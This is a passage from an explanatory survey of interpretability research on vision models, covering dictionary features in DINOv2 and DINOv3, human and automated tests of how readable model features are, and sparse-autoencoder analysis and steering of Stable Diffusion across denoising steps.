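A test with known causes gives better evidence. The researchers made collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and ran them through vision models. For each object, they then measured how accurately the best single dictionary entry indicated whether it was present. On DINOv2, the ordinary TopK autoencoder averaged 81% and the constrained one 94%. With four of 20 possible objects in each collage, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so the ordinary autoencoder's score is poor. But the dictionary had exactly as many entries as there were possible objects, and nobody knows that number for photographs.

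### What classification, segmentation and depth estimation use

The dictionary makes it possible to ask which concepts a task draws on. If a linear classifier has the weight vector $w$ for a category, its score for a representation $h$ splits into one part for each dictionary entry:

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i),$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of entry $i$. Fel and colleagues took the average of $z_i$ over many tokens, multiplied it by $w \cdot d_i$, and used the result as the importance of entry $i$. This measures what a classifier trained on top of DINOv2 uses, which need not be what DINOv2's own later layers use.

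For several animals in ImageNet, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important dictionary entries was an "Elsewhere" entry. In a photograph of a rabbit on grass, such an entry is active on the grass but not on the rabbit. If the rabbit is removed from the picture, the entry is no longer active, so it is not a grass detector.

An entry that is active on one patch may be about another, because by the last layer attention has had many chances to copy information between patches. Here the entry is active on the grass but not on the rabbit. Someone who looked only at that pattern might conclude that the classifier recognises rabbits by their usual background, a common fault in image classifiers, and try to fix a problem that isn't there.

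To find which parts of a picture the entry depends on, the researchers ran the model 8,000 times for each explanation, hiding random parts of the picture. For every location, they averaged the entry's activation over the runs in which that location stayed visible. The resulting maps showed the animal as the most important region, although the entry was active outside the animal.

These entries can matter so much because the classifier uses the average of all the patch tokens, along with the summary token. Suppose a rabbit fills 56 of the 256 patches, an "Elsewhere" entry has strength 1 on the other 200, and an entry for ears has strength 2 on 6 patches. Averaged over all 256 patches, their strengths are 0.78 and 0.05. If both directions match the rabbit category equally well, the "Elsewhere" entry contributes about 17 times as much to the score as the ears entry. Fel and colleagues suggest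 that spreading the evidence this way also helps when something partly hides the animal.

They interpret the "Elsewhere" entries as a learned negation, roughly "the object exists, but this patch is not it". The dictionary itself could produce the same pattern. DINOv2 might mark every patch with the information that the picture contains a rabbit, while the autoencoder, which can use only 8 entries per patch, uses more specific entries for ears and paws on the rabbit itself. The general entry would then not activate on those patches, much as an entry for words that start with "s" can fail to activate on "short". Projecting the rabbit's own patch vectors onto the "Elsewhere" direction would test this. If the values are high there too, the negation comes from the dictionary and not from DINOv2.

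Segmentation, the task of assigning each pixel to an object or region, used a narrower set of entries. The 50 most important were all active along contours, such as the edges of limbs, ears or towers, and their directions were unusually similar.

For depth estimation, the researchers altered pictures in five ways, for instance by blurring them, suppressing shadows or warping their geometry, and recorded how the 100 most important entries responded. The entries fell into three main families:

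- **Perspective:** converging lines and other signs of projection, which were sensitive to warping.
- **Shadows:** gradual changes in lighting and cast shadows, which were sensitive to a filter that suppresses them.
- **Texture:** changes between sharp and smooth regions, which were sensitive to blur.

People use similar cues to judge depth with one eye. DINOv2 was not trained on depth, but the probes that picked out these entries were, and some entries responded to a mixture of cues.

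The dictionary also helps explain the register tokens. Hundreds of entries were active only on them, and those the researchers inspected represented properties of the whole picture, including its lighting, motion blur, lens distortion and artistic style. Only one entry was exclusive to the summary token, and it was active in every picture.

### Where sparse directions fall short

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a representation is a sparse sum of directions that are nearly at right angles. Fel and colleagues started from this hypothesis but found several things that fit it badly.

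Three entries were active across the whole data set rather than sparsely, and they encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Many other entries pointed in more similar directions than random vectors would, and the entries moved further from being at right angles to each other during training. Some pairs pointed in almost opposite directions and had opposite meanings, such as white and black shirts.

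This evidence is less direct than it looks, because the autoencoder also shapes the dictionary. The constraint that made the entries stable also makes them more alike. In the *Archetypal SAE* experiments on DINOv2, the highest similarity between any two entries was 0.97 with the constraint and 0.73 without it, for dictionaries of the same size. Opposite pairs are also unsurprising when strengths cannot be negative, because an axis with two meaningful ends then needs two entries. Most sparse autoencoders also find the active entries in a single step. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that such an encoder is guaranteed to find the right entries only if they are sufficiently dissimilar, so it works best when the assumption under test is true.

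The researchers also studied the patch vectors without using the dictionary. Within one picture, the vectors vary along only a few dimensions and change smoothly across an object. This smooth structure persisted after the researchers removed the position information, so it doesn't come only from the location code each patch starts with. Linear probes could recover a patch's exact location up to layer 8, after which their accuracy collapsed, and by the last layers only a two-dimensional position code remained.

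### Sums of mixtures

Fel and colleagues propose that DINOv2 builds each token from archetypes, which are particular points in the space of activations. The archetypes come in groups, perhaps one for animals, one for colours and one for textures. A token takes a weighted average within each of a few groups, and the averages add up:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S}\, \sum_{j \in T_i} z_j\, a_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j \in T_i} z_j = 1 \text{ for each group } i \in S.$$

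Here $a_j$ is an archetype, $T_i$ is a group, and $S$ is the small set of groups that the token uses. This is the Minkowski representation hypothesis, named after the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one shape to every point of another.

Suppose one group contains rabbit at $(4,0)$ and cat at $(0,4)$, and another contains dark at $(0,0)$ and bright at $(1,1)$. A token that is three-quarters rabbit, one-quarter cat and halfway between dark and bright is

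$$0.75\,(4,0) + 0.25\,(0,4) + 0.5\,(0,0) + 0.5\,(1,1) = (3.5,\ 1.5).$$

All possible tokens lie in a rectangle with corners at $(4,0)$, $(5,1)$, $(1,5)$ and $(0,4)$. A token can't be more like a rabbit than the rabbit archetype is, and becoming more like a rabbit makes it less like a cat. With sparse directions, the strengths of "rabbit" and "cat" could increase independently, with no built-in limit.

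The main theoretical argument for the hypothesis is that attention has a similar structure, since each head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the layer adds these outputs. But those vectors are calculated from the current picture, whereas under the hypothesis, the archetypes are the same for all pictures. A transformer layer also adds the token's previous vector and applies a nonlinear step, so the argument doesn't establish that the final representations have this form.

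Fel and colleagues call their experimental evidence preliminary. In one test, about ten archetypes fitted to the tokens of a single picture reconstructed those tokens with less error than the sparse autoencoder did. The comparison was tilted toward the archetypes, because they were fitted to each picture separately while the autoencoder's dictionary had to work for all of ImageNet. The archetypes also formed groups whose members tended to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts, although the researchers found these groups by sorting the archetypes into clusters.

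Another test compared a straight line between two tokens with a path through neighbouring tokens. The straight line soon left the region where real tokens lie. The other path stayed close to that region, but a path made of real tokens would do so under almost any theory. A sum of convex shapes is also convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it, as with the rectangle in the example. The straight-line result therefore fits the hypothesis only if different tokens use different groups, or if real tokens leave large parts of the permitted region empty.

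### What would decide between the two views

Reconstruction error alone cannot distinguish the views, because a sum of mixtures is also a weighted sum of dictionary entries, and the views differ only in their constraints. A fairer test would learn one set of archetypes from many pictures, fix the groups in advance, and check on new pictures whether the weights in each group add up to 1. If "rabbit" and "cat" rise together in the same token without either displacing the other, they don't belong to the same group of this kind.

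Steering is another way to test the two views. On the directional view, researchers add a rabbit-minus-cat direction to the example token, which moves it to $(3.5 + \alpha,\ 1.5 - \alpha)$, and the view sets no limit on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the token reaches $(4.5, 0.5)$, where it is all rabbit and still half bright. At $\alpha = 3$ it reaches $(6.5, -1.5)$, far outside the rectangle. On the archetype view, researchers should instead shift the weights within the group towards the rabbit and stop when the rabbit's weight reaches 1.

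Fel and colleagues note that steering other models often stops helping, or makes things worse, when it is too strong. This is consistent with their hypothesis but hardly confirms it, since most theories predict problems far from natural inputs. A stricter test would be to predict the stopping point from the archetypes before steering, then check whether the effect peaks there.

Under the archetype view, a model's activations alone don't reveal how its archetypes are grouped. A regular hexagon, for example, is both the sum of three line segments and the sum of two triangles, so if a model's activations filled a hexagon, it could be mixing either three pairs of archetypes or two sets of three. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general, and suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to find the groups.

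*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) still treats features as directions, but looks for them in "centroids", vectors that describe how the network transforms its inputs, rather than in activations. It compares DINOv2 and DINOv3 using sparse autoencoders trained on both kinds of vector, and reports that the centroids agree more reliably across models than the activations do.

### How DINOv3 keeps patch features local

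These patch-level explanations work best if a patch's vector mostly describes that patch, but this becomes less true with long training. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a self-supervised encoder with 6.7 billion parameters, about six times as many as the largest DINOv2. As its training continued, accuracy on ImageNet kept rising, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. Early in training, maps of which patches resembled a chosen patch were smooth and confined to one object. Later, they included many unrelated patches.

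Registers could not prevent this. DINOv3 had them from the start, and the lengths of its patch vectors stayed stable, but the vectors became more similar to the summary token. The loss for whole images seems to have gradually come to outweigh the loss for patches.

The remedy, called Gram anchoring, uses an earlier copy of the network whose patches were still local. Let $X_S$ be the matrix of the current network's patch vectors for one picture, each scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ the same for the earlier copy. The matrix $XX^\top$, known as the Gram matrix, contains the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. The added loss is

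$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \rVert_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of similarities. Suppose a picture has two patches of dog and one of grass. In the earlier copy, the dog patches have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the grass. If the similarity to the grass later rises to 0.6, each of the two dog–grass pairs adds $0.5^2$ twice, because the matrix lists every pair in both orders, and the loss is 1.

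The team applied this loss only after a million steps, and it still repaired badly degraded features, with large gains within 10,000 more. Running the earlier copy on pictures at twice the resolution and then shrinking its feature maps gave smoother similarities to imitate:

| Earlier copy used | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20k segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
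| From step 200,000 | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| From step 200,000, double resolution | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| From step 100,000, double resolution | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

A copy from step 1,000,000 worked worse because its patches had already lost their locality. Classification fell by 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points in exchange for a large improvement in local features. But this small trade-off concerns where information is stored, and people may still be unable to name a perfectly local feature. Researchers have tested people's understanding of DINOv2's and DINOv3's features separately.

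Like InfoNCE, the Gram loss stays the same when all the vectors are rotated together, so it can keep the dog's vectors separate from the grass's without giving any coordinate a fixed meaning.

*The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) distinguishes two aspects of locality, appearance and correspondence. Appearance is how well a probe can recover properties of the pixels, and correspondence is whether the same part of an object gets similar vectors in different views. Gram anchoring compares patches only within one view, so it doesn't directly enforce either. When the anchor was a checkpoint of the original DINO, correspondence improved substantially in a mid-sized transformer, while changes in appearance were small and mixed. In a larger transformer, the deep layers kept more information about appearance, but correspondence did not consistently improve.

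## Human tests of the features of six vision models

Fel and colleagues worked out what DINOv2's dictionary entries mean largely by inspecting them. Other people might not see the same meanings, or might find another model's features easier to understand. Researchers can test this by giving people a task they should fail if they misunderstand the feature.

### The two-choice test

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave people such a task for nine image models. They picked about 84 units at random from each model, where a unit is a neuron or a channel (one neuron's output across all positions in the picture). In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activate the unit most strongly and nine that activate it least, then had to say which of two new images activates it strongly. Guessing would be right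 50% of the time.

The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Participants were right roughly 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and participants did slightly worse on the most modern designs. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but participants' accuracy did not vary with it.

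GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the network that Olah found easier to read than its predecessors, so the study starts about where his observations stopped. It found that scale didn't improve readability after GoogLeNet, but it can't show whether readability had improved in earlier networks.

The 80% figure also overstates how easy the units are to understand, because the new images were the ones in ImageNet that produced the most extreme activations. When Zimmermann and colleagues instead took the new images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, scores dropped sharply on the two models they retested. People could recognise the images that activated a unit most strongly but knew much less about how it responded to others.

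### From nine models to 835

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity tuned to human judgments. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating examples, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two new images, and $s(q, E)$ the average similarity of an image to a set of examples. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

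$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and the researchers fitted the constant $\alpha$ to a small sample of human scores. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials. These scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the human results across models and 0.80 across single units.

Zimmermann and colleagues used the program to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Better ImageNet classifiers tended to have less readable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. They also tracked one network during training. Its score jumped to about 0.93 during the first pass through the data, then declined while its accuracy kept rising. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as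 ones for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

This is fairly strong evidence for a trade-off, since it covers so many models. But it concerns single units, which superposition can make confusing.

### Right answers without understanding

A flaw in the two-choice test affects both studies. If the nine weakly activating images all show corn, and so does one of the two new images, a participant can pick the other new image without knowing what activates the unit.

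Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this matters by repeating the test on two of the nine models with uninformative examples. They replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance.

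ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's baseline, which leaves ResNet-50 with 23 points and ViT-B/32 with more than 26, and conclude that the ranking reverses. But ResNet-50's higher baseline left it less room to improve. It gained 23 of a possible 40 points and ViT-B/32 gained 26.4 of a possible 46.4, which is 57% for both. The models tie on this calculation, so the control shows that the original test cannot rank them, but not that the transformer is easier to interpret.

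Small differences between the nine models therefore mean little, though a large benefit from scale would be easier to detect. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel decided in advance that a difference of 10 points would matter in practice. The two baselines differ by 6.4 points.

The automated score has the same weakness. If the strongly activating examples are uninformative, both new images are about equally similar to them, and the two terms with $E^+$ roughly cancel. This leaves $s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-)$, which is positive whenever the weakly activating image looks more like the other weakly activating ones than the strongly activating image does. The program then beats chance by elimination, as people do. Nobody has measured how much this inflates the score of each of the 835 models, so it could account for part of the −0.5.

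### Pointing and naming

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people can't solve by elimination, and used them to test the features of six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labels. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are self-supervised, and CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with captions. The researchers call the last four "foundation models" because people use them as a base for many tasks. All six are about the same size except ViT-S, which is smaller.

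They chose the features to test in four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each model, using ImageNet photographs. This gives 7,680 features per model (3,840 for ViT-S).
2. Train a linear classifier for ImageNet's categories on top of each model.
3. Take one photograph from each of 559 broad categories, the same photographs for all six models.
4. For each photograph, select the three features that contribute most to the classifier's prediction, leaving out any that are active on more than 10% of patches.

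The test used the same photographs for every model, so it compared features with similar functions in different models. It covered between 545 and 1,305 distinct features per model.

For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image that activates it strongly, nine photographs that do the same, and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps were made with RISE, which hides random parts of a picture, as Fel and colleagues did to explain the "Elsewhere" entries. In the pointing task, participants clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph. In the naming task, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

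A click's score depends on the new photograph's own heatmap. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a value no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and $p_\mu$ the share with a value no higher than the heatmap's mean. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2mm] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a feature depends on a dog's ear, so that 70% of the heatmap's pixels are below the mean. A click near the ear lands on a pixel at the 91st percentile of heat. This is 21 of the 30 percentile points above the mean, so the click scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.85$. A click on the grass, at the 35th percentile, scores 0.25. A click on a pixel of exactly average heat always scores 0.5, however concentrated the heatmap is.

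Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but random clicks have an expected score of $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.40 in this example and lower for more concentrated heatmaps. The scoring rule therefore somewhat disadvantages concentrated features, so it can't by itself explain why they later turned out to be the easier ones.

People don't click at random, because they tend to know that the main object matters. Clicking on it may often work even for someone who doesn't understand the feature. Repeating the pointing task with uninformative examples would show how often people succeed this way for each model, but Colin and colleagues report that control only for the old test.

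The naming task had two measures, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity, according to CLIP, between a description and small crops around the hottest spots in the nine photographs. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature have an average plausibility of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

### How the six models scored

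| Model | Trained on | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

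Pointing scores are multiplied by 100. ViT-B beat all four foundation models on every measure except confidence, and the differences were statistically significant, though some were small. ViT-B's descriptions scored 0.083 above the baseline of 0.19 and DINOv2's scored 0.069 above it, so by this measure people described DINOv2's features about five-sixths as well as ViT-B's.

People were most confident about DINOv2, the model that ranked last in pointing and agreement, and second to last in plausibility. The differences in confidence are slight, but they don't follow accuracy. A researcher who feels sure they understand a DINOv2 feature should therefore test their description of it on new pictures before relying on it.

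The two networks trained on labels are the only pair that differ mainly in size. The larger one did better in pointing and agreement, and about equally well in plausibility. This goes against the idea that larger networks are harder to interpret, though one pair can't establish a trend.

### Whether capability is the cause

Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are unrelated. They calculated how the three interpretability measures correlate with various properties of the six models. An asterisk marks the correlations that reached significance at the 5% level:

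| Property of the model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation (ADE20k) | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping patches by object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Locality of features | 0.91* | 0.99* | 0.82* |
| Agreement with people on broad similarity | 0.84* | 0.85* | 0.85* |
| Agreement with people on fine similarity | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |

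None of the nine correlations with capability is significant, but with only six models, a correlation must be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to reach significance. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval around −0.48 runs from about −0.93 to 0.54, which includes a steep trade-off, no relation and a moderate benefit. If the true correlation were −0.5, as in the study of 835 models, a test with six models would detect it only about one time in six. Seven of the nine values are negative, and the one for segmentation and plausibility (−0.77, with a p-value of 0.072) is close to significance. These results therefore don't show that capability and interpretability are unrelated.

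Comparing pairs of models gives better evidence for their conclusion. DINOv2 and SigLIP match CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but score about 8 points lower in pointing. DINOv3 is among the most capable of the six and also scores well above DINOv2. So something other than accuracy must affect readability, although accuracy may also affect it.

Colin and colleagues also suggest that foundation models may owe part of their success to "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. Olah made a similar guess about very strong models. This idea is in some tension with the claim that capability does not reduce interpretability, because the same features would improve performance and make the models harder to understand.

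### Whether ImageNet favours the networks trained on labels

Every stage of the test used ImageNet, whose photographs were used to train the sparse autoencoders and as test images, and whose categories determined which features counted as important. This probably helps networks trained to sort photographs into named categories. A foundation model trained on a wider range of images may have clear features for maps, handwriting or medical scans that an ImageNet classifier would rarely use. The higher scores of label-trained networks in reverse probing raised a similar concern.

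The choice of layer may add to the advantage. Colin and colleagues tested only the last layer, where labels influence a classifier most directly. The gap might be smaller in earlier layers. (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel sampled units from many layers.)

Colin and colleagues did check several other possible explanations:

- **Quality of the autoencoders.** The autoencoders for ViT-S and ViT-B reconstructed activations equally well, yet the models' pointing scores differ by 5.7 points. SigLIP had the best reconstruction and one of the lowest scores.
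- **Unstable features.** Between 50% and 84% of the features reappeared when the researchers trained a second autoencoder from a different random start. Counting only those changed no pointing score by more than 3.3 points, and both networks trained on labels stayed on top.
- **The scoring model for descriptions.** With six other image-and-text models in place of CLIP, ViT-B still had the highest plausibility among the five models of its size, and SigLIP the lowest.
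- **The heatmap method.** Scoring the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC, left ViT-B first, but it reduced its lead over DINOv3 from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP.

The first three checks make it unlikely that the gap comes from a poor autoencoder or from CLIP's preferences. In the heatmap check, DINOv2 and SigLIP remain well behind the supervised baseline, but DINOv3 and CLIP come close to it. All the checks use ImageNet photographs, so the main objection remains. Answering it would require repeating the tasks with pictures that give neither group of models an obvious advantage, and with features chosen without ImageNet's categories.

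### Locality and broad categories

Locality is the degree to which a feature is active in a small region of an image. Colin and colleagues measured it with the Hoyer index of a feature's heatmap $x$, which has $n$ pixels:

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1 / \lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}.$$

A four-pixel heatmap with all its heat on one pixel, $(1,0,0,0)$, scores 1. An even heatmap, $(1,1,1,1)$, scores 0, and $(1,1,0,0)$ scores 0.59. The index doesn't depend on where the hot pixels are, so two in opposite corners score the same as two side by side. A second measure, based on how well the heatmaps compress, partly captures whether the hot pixels are grouped. Its correlations were in the expected direction but were significant only for agreement.

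It makes sense that concentrated features are easier to understand, because a person can more easily name what a heatmap shows and decide where to click when it highlights a wheel than when it covers half a street. DINOv3 fits this explanation, since its Gram anchoring loss was designed to keep patch features local. But DINOv3 differs from DINOv2 in other ways too, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that loss.

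The very high correlations partly result from the method, because the RISE heatmaps determine the locality score, the click scores, the crops used for plausibility and part of what participants see. A vague heatmap therefore makes the task harder as well as lowering measured locality. The agreement score depends least on the heatmaps, because it only compares people's descriptions with each other. Its correlation is 0.82 (p = 0.048).

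Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had looked for a similar effect among single units, but neither the local contrast nor the sparseness of a unit's activations predicted how well people did. Both findings can be true, because this one compares units within a model and the other compares the averages of six models. Colin and colleagues have pointing scores for nearly 6,000 features, so they could test whether the more local features within each model are also easier.

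The other promising predictor of readability was a model's agreement with people about broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Agreement about fine similarity, such as between two species of butterfly, did not predict readability. The correlation for broad similarity was significant on one data set, THINGS, but not on another, where the correlations were 0.6 to 0.71. Colin and colleagues calculated more than 30 correlations, so one or two would probably reach significance by chance. They acknowledge that locality and broad similarity may rise together across the six models, in which case the data can't show which one matters.

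(They describe all these figures as Spearman correlations, which use only the models' ranks. Six untied ranks cannot produce a value of 0.91, so the figures may be Pearson correlations, which a single unusual model can change a great deal.)

### Reading one dimension at a time

*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) uses a simpler method, without sparse autoencoders, to test whether a model's own coordinates line up with human categories. It takes the summary token's 768 numbers from DINOv2 and from a supervised ViT-Base, and keeps only their signs. If a dimension is positive for 85% of primate pictures and 20% of other pictures, its score for "primate" is $(1 + 0.85 - 0.20)/2 = 0.825$. A dimension that is positive equally often for both groups scores 0.5.

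A category counted as detected if at least one dimension scored above 0.70. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, DINOv2 detected 9 of 12 categories, missing vehicles (0.667), dogs (0.666) and food (0.697). The supervised network detected 11, missing only food (0.679).

The count depends heavily on the cut-off. At 0.66, both networks detected all 12 categories, while at 0.75 DINOv2 detected three and the supervised network seven. Small categories can also pass by chance. If the signs were coin tosses, about nine of the 768 dimensions would score above 0.70 for any random group of 11 pictures. DINOv2 had nine such dimensions for flowers, a category with 11 pictures. Its score for dogs, based on 118 pictures, was far above what chance would produce but counted as a miss. At layer 11 instead of the last layer, both networks detected all 12 categories and scored higher than they did for random groups of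 pictures.

The difference is clearer in a test that combined 50 dimensions. Nalagatla and colleagues counted how many of the dimensions' signs matched the expected pattern and used that count to separate animals from other things. This scored 0.977 for the supervised network and 0.831 for DINOv2, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A linear probe with fitted weights, apparently on the same task, scored 0.978 and 0.931. Because fitting the weights helped mainly with DINOv2, that model seems to hold most of the same information in a form that lines up less well with its coordinates, as one would expect from a loss that doesn't tie any coordinate to a category.

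DINOv2 also learned from a different and much larger collection of images, and that alone might make its coordinates line up less well with ImageNet's categories. The comparison therefore may not isolate the effect of supervision, although Nalagatla and colleagues say it does.

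## Stable Diffusion and SDXL Turbo read across denoising steps

DINOv2 processes a picture in one pass and returns only vectors. Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators with public weights, runs its network dozens of times to make one picture, so researchers have to follow its features across steps as well as layers.

### The parts of a latent diffusion model

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means that it removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and not from the pixels. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, describe three main parts:

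1. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors.
2. A denoising network, the U-Net, receives these vectors and the noisy latent and predicts the noise. Early versions of Stable Diffusion typically repeat this about 50 times.
3. A decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

The first half of the U-Net works on increasingly coarse grids of positions, down to a bottleneck in the middle, and the second half works back up to a fine grid. Skip connections carry information from the first half to the second without passing through the bottleneck. The prompt enters through cross-attention, which works like the attention in DINO except that each position computes its weights over the words of the prompt.

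Most versions run the U-Net twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. If the two predictions are $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_\varnothing$, the program uses

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_c + \omega\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing),$$

which exaggerates the prompt's effect. This is called classifier-free guidance.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, one block next to the bottleneck produces a 16 by 16 grid of vectors with 1,280 numbers each. That is 327,680 numbers per pass, or about 33 million over 50 steps with two passes each. A feature's effect can also depend on the step. An "apple" feature in the lower right of the grid might help place an apple there during the first step but affect only the texture of its skin during the last.

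### Attention maps, bottleneck edits and probes

The earliest methods used parts of the network that already had some link to words or regions. A cross-attention map shows how much weight each position in the image gives to one word of the prompt, and so where that word has its effect. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, credit Tang and colleagues with using these maps to link words to regions in 2022. The maps cover only words in the prompt, so a shadow the prompt doesn't mention has no map.

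Kwon and colleagues (2023) and Haas and colleagues (2024) edited the bottleneck, looking for directions in its activations that change the picture in ways people can describe. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) used probes and interventions to study scene depth and the separation of foreground from background.

### What the first step reveals about the layout

Tinaz and colleagues trained autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the first, middle and last of 50 denoising steps. They used the bottleneck block and the nearest block on either side, and trained a separate autoencoder for each combination of block, step and pass (with or without the prompt). Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 5,120 entries and learned from pictures for 200,000 prompts. Its input was the update that the block adds to the vector at each position.

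To name the entries, they generated pictures for another 40,000 prompts and used existing vision software to outline and label the objects. An entry received an object's name if its active area and the object had a Jaccard overlap above 0.5. The researchers could then predict where a church, for example, would appear in a finished picture:

1. At each position, find the most active entries and turn their names into a word vector. (Related words have similar word vectors.)
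2. Mark the position if its vector is close enough to the one for "church".
3. Compare the marked area with the church in the finished picture.

On 5,000 new prompts, predictions from the bottleneck's activations at the first step had an average overlap score of about 0.26, which means that predicted and actual areas of equal size would share about 41% of each. The prediction is rough, but the network's estimate of the clean picture at that step shows nothing recognisable. The block after the bottleneck, which has a finer grid, predicted the layout more accurately. The scores had levelled off by the middle step, partly because the software's outlines were imperfect, but the entries continued to become more specific. The predicted mask for one church covered the whole building at the middle step but left out its doors and windows at the last step, probably because these now had their own entries.

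Some of the 0.26 may come from general patterns in pictures, such as main objects tending to be near the centre. A mask that always covered the centre would also score above zero. The layout is also predictable in principle, because the sampler that Tinaz and colleagues used, DDIM, normally adds no fresh noise along the way, so the prompt and the starting noise already determine the picture. They found that the network computes part of the layout in its first pass, in a form simple enough to read, even though the layout still looks undecided in the intermediate pictures.

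### Moving objects and changing styles

Tinaz and colleagues also tested whether these entries control the picture. They tried to confine an object to one quarter of it by changing the bottleneck's update $\Delta_{ij}$ at each position $(i,j)$:

$$\tilde\Delta_{ij} = \begin{cases} \Delta_{ij} + \beta \sum_c f_c & \text{inside the chosen quarter,} \\ \Delta_{ij} - \sum_c f_c & \text{elsewhere.} \end{cases}$$

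The $f_c$ are the dictionary directions whose names include the object. The researchers scaled the strength, $\beta$, to the size of the autoencoder's activations at each position. For style, they added a single direction across the whole picture.

The placement test used ten objects, such as a bee, a book and a dog, and chance success was 25%. The style test used entries for cartoons, beaches and paintings on 1,000 prompts. An edit counted as successful if it increased the picture's CLIP similarity to the entry's words. LPIPS measures how different the edited picture looks from the original, with 0 for identical pictures.

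| Stage of the run | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | Average rise in similarity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (first 40%) | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle (next 40%) | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late (last 20%) | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Early edits could move objects, but early style edits mostly rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style. By the middle stage the layout was nearly fixed. Adding "book" to the upper left of one picture then turned a teacup there into a book instead of moving the large book that filled most of the scene. Style edits worked best at this stage, and late edits changed only fine texture. The success rates for style are a lenient measure, since an edit that changed the similarity at random would succeed about half the time. The average rise in similarity is better evidence, and it was three times as large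 in the middle as at either end.

However, the edit strength differed between stages. For placement, $\beta$ was 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 late, so weaker edits may explain part of the drop. They probably don't explain all of it, because the middle edits were already strong enough to distort the pictures.

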